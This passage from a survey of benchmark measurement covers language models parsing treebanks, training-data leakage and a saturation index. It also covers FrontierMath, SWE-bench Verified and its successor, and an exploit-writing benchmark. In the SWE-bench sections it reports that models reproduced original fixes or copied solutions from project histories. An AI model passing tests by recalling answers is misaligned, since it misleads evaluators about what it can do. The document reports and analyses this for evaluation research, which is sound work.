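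The African results are the hardest to interpret. Gemini tagged 86.7 per cent of words correctly, close to the trained tool's 88.4 per cent, but was far behind on links. Buzaaba and colleagues found that, when given no examples, Gemini chose the right head for 65 per cent of possessives but always gave them a more general relation label than the correct one. The wrong labels seem to reflect an annotation convention, since a model can hardly guess a special label for possessives that most treebanks lack. Yet with five examples it still labelled only 7.5 per cent correctly, perhaps because randomly chosen examples seldom include a possessive.

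For auxiliary verbs, Gemini found the right head only 39 per cent of the time. Where the treebank links a series of auxiliaries in a chain, Gemini tended to draw a flat structure. Buzaaba and colleagues attribute this to difficulty with the construction itself. Some of the errors could also come from annotation convention, because their scheme makes the auxiliary the head, while the more widely used Universal Dependencies scheme attaches auxiliaries to the main verb.

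Other errors involve neither grammar nor conventions. Adel and colleagues had Gemini split raw text into tokens itself. In a sample of 500 sentences, 56 per cent of its tokenisation errors were tokens that did not occur in the input, such as the English words *index* and *village*.

### Has the treebank leaked into the training data?

A language model's training data could include the *Journal* sentences or even their trees. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues took the 20 per cent of tokens to which a model gave the lowest probability and averaged how improbable they were. Text from the training data should score lower, because the model should give its tokens higher probabilities. The *Journal* sentences scored 9.59, and Wikipedia sentences that were very probably in the training data scored 7.13, so Zhang and colleagues thought leakage unlikely.

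The check used only the smallest Llama model, which scored 11.6 on the *Journal*, so the result provides no evidence about GPT-4. Financial news from 1989 may also be less predictable than an encyclopaedia, whether or not a model has seen it. The check covers only the sentences, not the trees that contain the test answers.

The parsing scores are better evidence. A model that had memorised the *Journal* trees should do far worse on other text. GPT-4's error (100 minus F1) rose by about a third, from 26.6 to 35.0, while the error of the parser trained on *Journal* trees tripled. A weaker form of leakage is almost certain, however. Zhang and colleagues' prompt doesn't list the labels, so GPT-4's training text must have included many of the Penn labels, probably in papers, textbooks and software manuals.

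New treebanks offer a cleaner test because a model cannot have memorised unpublished trees. Abo Mokh and colleagues created the dialect trees themselves, but took the Standard Arabic trees for the same sentences from a treebank published in 2022. Without examples, Gemini scored 75.3 on the development text in Standard Arabic and 71.3 on the dialects. Leakage could account for some of that gap, though Gemini has probably also seen much more text in Standard Arabic. With ten examples, it scored 86.1 on Standard Arabic and 87.6 on the dialects, so leaked trees cannot be the main reason for its high scores.

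### Ranking systems that were never built for the test

The best trained parsers differ by a few tenths of a point on the *Journal*, while just giving GPT-4 relevant examples from the treebank changed its score by ten points. The leaderboard is therefore precise for systems that have learned the treebank's conventions but very imprecise for those that haven't. GPT-4's score of 73.4 is far below the 2007 Berkeley parser's score of about 90, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 is worse at working out how English sentences fit together.

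In Coppola's small experiments, language models did poorly at full dependency parsing but well at resolving one kind of ambiguity. GPT-4o, without examples, gave 12.4 per cent of words the right head in a full parse, against 91.3 per cent for the Stanford parser. But on 20 sentences with an ambiguous prepositional phrase, as in *I prefer the morning flight through Denver*, GPT-4 attached the phrase correctly 19 times and the Stanford parser 10 times. Coppola concluded that language models cannot produce exact parses directly and need a grammar to do it. That conclusion is now out of date. GPT-5.2, also without examples, found the right head for 84.1 per cent of words in the Arabic treebank.

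The ranking of conventional taggers and language models can also reverse on unusual text. One letter Tichý and colleagues used was written by a pauper whose spelling was far from standard. CLAWS tagged 77.4 per cent of it correctly, and the best language model tagged 96.3 per cent.

A prompted model's high score needs equally careful interpretation, because much of it can come from the treebank. In the best Arabic set-up, the prompts for the test sentences drew on 67 per cent of the parsing treebank's sentences. Gemini was also 1,000 to 8,000 times slower than the trained tools, and the test runs cost over 200 dollars. A trained parser is still the better choice for labelling more newspaper text by the Penn manual, and the leaderboard is a good guide for that purpose.

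To find out which system analyses sentences better, researchers would need experts to judge the parses without knowing which system produced them. In *THIVLVC* (2026), a study in which a language model revises a parser's analysis of Latin sentences, annotators see two anonymised parses side by side, with the differences highlighted, and choose one of five verdicts.

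## 2022 to 2026: measuring saturation across many benchmarks

Scores on the *Journal* tests have risen slowly for three decades. To judge whether this is typical, one has to look at many other benchmarks, as two groups have done since 2022.

### Record scores on 3,765 benchmarks

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in language processing and computer vision. Its data came from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates, so many never attracted enough interest to show a trend.

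For the others, they drew a curve of the record score over time and kept those with at least five entries spread over at least a year. They used a self-organising map, a neural network that places similar shapes close together, to sort the remaining 1,079 curves into three groups. In 460 of them (43 per cent), the record rose steadily. In 378 (35 per cent), it came close to its final value early and then hardly moved, and in 241 (22 per cent), it stayed flat for a long time before a sudden jump.

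Ott and colleagues also needed a way to compare gains on different scales. They divided each new record's gain by the total gain from the first result, A, to the last, M:

r = (new record − previous record)/(M − A).

By this measure, Collins accounts for 47 per cent of the total gain over TnT among the six taggers that Gorman and Bedrick studied, LAPOS for 8, Stanford for 7, NLP4J for 23 and Flair for 15. The shares add up to 100 per cent whether the final score is 60 or 97.85, so they show when progress happened but not how much room is left. Ott and colleagues would have preferred a realistic floor and ceiling for each benchmark, but nobody had worked these out for more than a few. They point out that mislabelled items can make a perfect score impossible, as happens with the *Journal* tags.

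The largest relative gains in language processing came around 2018 and 2019, about when parsing errors halved. From 2019, many benchmarks had no new records. Record scores can stop rising because methods have stopped improving, because researchers have lost interest, or because the scores are already near the test's ceiling, and the scores alone don't show which.

### An index built from the top five scores

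Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure saturation directly. They started from 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by language model developers, kept mainly those that at least five reports had used, and added some to cover more kinds of test. This gave them 60 text benchmarks in current use, none based on the *Journal*.

They distinguish saturation from stagnation by whether the top scores are near the ceiling. Neither definition uses human scores, because a benchmark can still separate models that all outperform people.

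Their index needs three numbers: the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of test items n. It takes the gap between the two scores, divides it by the standard error of that gap, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

```
SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^0.5 )
R  = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
S  = exp(−R²)
```

S is close to 1 when the five scores are close together, which makes R small, and close to 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call the index very low below 0.01, low below 0.3, moderate below 0.7, high below 0.9, and very high at 0.9 or above.

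The ordinary formula divides by n, but theirs divides by n^0.5, the square root of n, so a test of 10,000 items is treated as if it had 100. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated just because of their size. They chose the square root for convenience and did not measure how much independent evidence each test contains.

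### The index for *Journal* tagging

Gorman and Bedrick's scores from retraining the taggers on the standard split provide all the inputs for the formula. The five best scores range from 97.14 per cent for Collins to 97.74 per cent for Flair, on 129,654 tokens.

1. The square root of 129,654 is 360, so the test counts as 360 tokens.
2. The two variance terms are 0.9774 × 0.0226 = 0.0221 and 0.9714 × 0.0286 = 0.0278, which add up to 0.0499.
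3. The standard error is √(0.0499/360) = 0.0118, or 1.18 percentage points.
4. The gap is 0.60 points, so R = 0.51.
5. The index is exp(−0.26) = 0.77, which is high saturation.

Counting all 129,654 tokens lowers the standard error to 0.06 of a point, raises R to 9.7, and makes the index zero to forty decimal places. The same five scores can therefore be rated highly saturated or not saturated at all, depending on how many of the test set's tokens the calculation counts.

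The effective sample size is much closer to the full token count than to its square root. Using the square root makes the standard error 19 times as large as it would be for independent tokens. Tokens are not independent, but even in Miller's DROP example, clustering only tripled the standard error. Even if each of the 5,462 test sentences counted as a single item, the index for tagging would be low, at 0.02. Gorman and Bedrick's results also support this, since their paired tests showed a significant difference between every two of these taggers on the standard split.

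The list of taggers is also a problem, because Akhtar and colleagues define saturation for the best models at a given time, and these five date from 2002 to 2018. Five taggers from a single year would probably have closer scores and a higher index.

The size discount also matters for other benchmarks. The next table lists the five that Akhtar and colleagues work through, plus tagging. The last column repeats the calculation with every item counted.

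| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index | Index with every item counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed, renewed regularly) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| *Journal* tagging | 129,654 | 0.6 | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
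| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

When Akhtar and colleagues counted every item, the order of the 60 benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18 per cent stayed in the same band. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, the rank correlation was again 0.92, and 48 per cent stayed in the same band. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks, but a label such as "high" means little by itself.

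The bands also fit badly with the significance test in the same paper. Akhtar and colleagues treat two scores as alike if they are no more than 1.96 standard errors apart, which corresponds to an index of 0.02 or more. They cite Humanity's Last Exam, with an index of 0.22, as a benchmark that still separates models well, yet its top five models lie within 1.23 of the paper's standard errors, so the test would treat them as alike. The gap of 11.4 points on 2,500 questions suggests that the paper's standard error is too large.

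### What went with saturation

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index. Akhtar and colleagues compared the benchmarks on 14 properties and then fitted a regression on several of those properties at once. Age and test size had the most consistent effects, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated.

Age alone is only weakly related to saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 per cent were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, but the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that tuning against the same test for years pushes scores closer together, but say their data cannot establish the cause.

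The effect of test size comes partly from the formula. For any pair of scores, a test four times as large has twice the effective size, which doubles R² and squares the index. Tagging's index would fall from 0.77 to 0.59 with no change in any tagger. Larger tests do separate models better, but the regression isn't independent evidence for this, because test size is already part of the quantity it predicts.

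Several supposed safeguards made no clear difference:

- Secret test sets: the 4 private benchmarks had much the same indices as the 56 public ones.
- Open answers: the 31 benchmarks on which models write their own answers were no less saturated than the 28 on which they choose from a list.
- Several languages: the 16 multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than the 44 English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average.
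- Popularity: once age was taken into account, citations did not predict saturation (p = 0.12).

Four private benchmarks are too few to support the claim that secrecy doesn't help. Even if private benchmarks saturated half as often as public ones, or about one time in four, a sample of four would contain at least two saturated benchmarks about a quarter of the time.

Expert authorship was the only design choice that seemed to help. Benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as one that had lasted. But in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed five models from two companies that scored between 97.5 and 98.5 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI.

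### FrontierMath: from 6 to 98 per cent in fourteen months

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Tier 4 holds the hardest, which can take a specialist days. In July 2025, according to Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, the best model solved 6.3 per cent of them and most leading models solved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* record the next steps, and OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra the last ones:

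| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Solved | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | first | 3 of 48 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 Pro | first | 6 of 48 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | first | 18 of 48 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | second | 34 of 41 | 83.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | second | 36 of 41 | 87.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | second | 40 of 41 | 97.6 |

Taggers took 16 years, from 2002 to 2018, to remove a quarter of their errors on the *Wall Street Journal*, while models removed 97 per cent of their errors on Tier 4 in fourteen months.

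Part of the jump in the middle of the table comes from a change in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If all 19 errors had made right answers count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 62 per cent on the first version. The progress is still real, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are 14.6 points apart on the same version.

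Leaked answers don't seem to explain it either. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those 28 and 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the difference was not significant.

By September an AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. However, the index for the five models in OpenAI's table is 0.18, or low saturation, because their scores are still widely spread, from 97.6 to 73.2 per cent. The results differ because Epoch AI's verdict is about how much room the best model has left to improve, while the index measures the distance between the best model and its rivals.

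### A high index at 3 per cent

Epoch AI's next test shows the reverse. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with a budget of 300 dollars per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none.

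By the same formula, the new test's index is 0.78, almost exactly that of *Journal* tagging. Yet models have made little progress on the new test, while *Journal* tagging is over thirty years old and close to its ceiling. The formula gives them similar values because it contains no estimate of the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. Distinguishing saturation from stagnation, as they do, therefore requires other evidence, such as an audit of the labels like Manning's.

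A high index at a middling score supports only limited conclusions. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a ceiling that no model can exceed, equal to the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. This share is I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and I(X;Y) is how much knowing the input reduces it. Extra context can resolve part of the remaining uncertainty, but the rest comes from matters of taste, which no context settles.

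Majumdar applied the index to four kinds of tests to look for signs of such ceilings. All but one of the writing tests had a high index, and most of these had top scores well below the maximum. The mathematics tests with a high index all had nearly perfect top scores. Results for question answering were mixed, and the more ambiguous tests levelled off early.

The pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Lean checks every answer to the Erdős problems exactly, so taste plays no part, and the scores bunch together near zero only because the problems are hard. Better models could likewise raise writing scores, or it could take better graders. Even in a task as simple as tagging the *Journal*, the two parts of the gap are hard to separate. Ratnaparkhi discovered that the tags of *about* look arbitrary until one knows which annotator labelled the article.

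### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source software. A model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Three software developers reviewed each problem before the set was released in August 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

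Progress had slowed, with the record rising from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required implementation details that the problem description didn't mention. One test failed any solution that didn't contain a function called *get_annotation*. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

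This comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier put the error rate at 5 to 10 per cent. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the record. Like Manning, OpenAI examined only failures, so it would have missed faults that let wrong solutions pass.

OpenAI also found that the models had been trained on some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about each problem, and for some problems all three could reproduce the original fix or the problem's wording. Gemini 3 Flash did so from the problem's ID alone. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. Taggers that copy the annotators' mistakes gain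 points in a similar way.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Some of these have tests that are too lenient, which would raise scores. But roughly a quarter of all tasks had other faults that should cause correct solutions to fail, so a model that relied on the task description alone should have scored around 75 per cent. Lucky guesses may explain part of the gap between 75 and 80.3, and copying may be another reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models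 copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

### Mastery or lost resolution

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news. If a test is valid and the best models all score near its ceiling, they may have mastered the task. Saturation becomes a problem when scores bunch together because the test is too small, too narrow or too noisy to show real differences between the models.

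One way to find out which has happened is to test the same systems on new items of the same kind. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5 per cent. On a version made from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, they scored 39.0 and 5.5 per cent. The new items may be harder as well as unfamiliar, but GPT-6 Astra had not mastered the task despite its perfect score, and the gap between the two models grew from 21.5 to 33.5 percentage points.

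The 2012 web competition did something similar for taggers, and some with nearly equal *Journal* scores ranked in the opposite order on web text. The *Journal* test had enough tokens but too narrow a range of text, a limitation that standard errors don't measure.

Scores on FrontierMath look more like mastery, at least of problems with known answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Success on a research question outside the test is better evidence than a few more points on the test, and the Erdős problems leave room to measure further progress.

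### Rules for revising and retiring a test

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders make their tests large or hard enough that the gaps between models exceed the measurement error. They also recommend refreshing the items, for example through adversarial collection or rotating hidden subsets. Leaderboards should show confidence intervals and the spread of the top scores beside the highest score. Finally, builders should decide at the design stage when to revise, expand or retire a benchmark, and the signal should be that the best systems no longer differ statistically.

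Refreshing a benchmark does not guarantee that it avoids saturation, since LiveBench and LiveCodeBench are both in the saturated half of the sample. Each has only 1,000 items, and a renewed test of that size can stay difficult but still fail to separate models with close scores.

The retirement signal needs a margin as well as a significance test, because a rule based on significance alone might never retire a test set as large as the *Journal* one for tagging. With Szymański and Gorman's margin, the signal would have flagged the nine years from Collins to Stanford, when the records hardly mattered.

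Such a rule would also have missed the faults in SWE-bench Verified, because an index of scores doesn't show whether the answer key is right. OpenAI found them only by paying engineers to read the failures. It now uses AI agents for some of that reading, which makes regular audits more affordable. An audit at fixed intervals, or whenever the top score stops rising, would be a sensible addition to the four recommendations.

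When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, it corrected or removed the faulty problems, numbered the new version, listed the changes by date and moved the old version to a separate page, so that readers would not confuse scores on the two. The Linguistic Data Consortium revised the *Journal* trees in a similar way in 2015, but researchers kept comparing parsers by their scores on the old ones.
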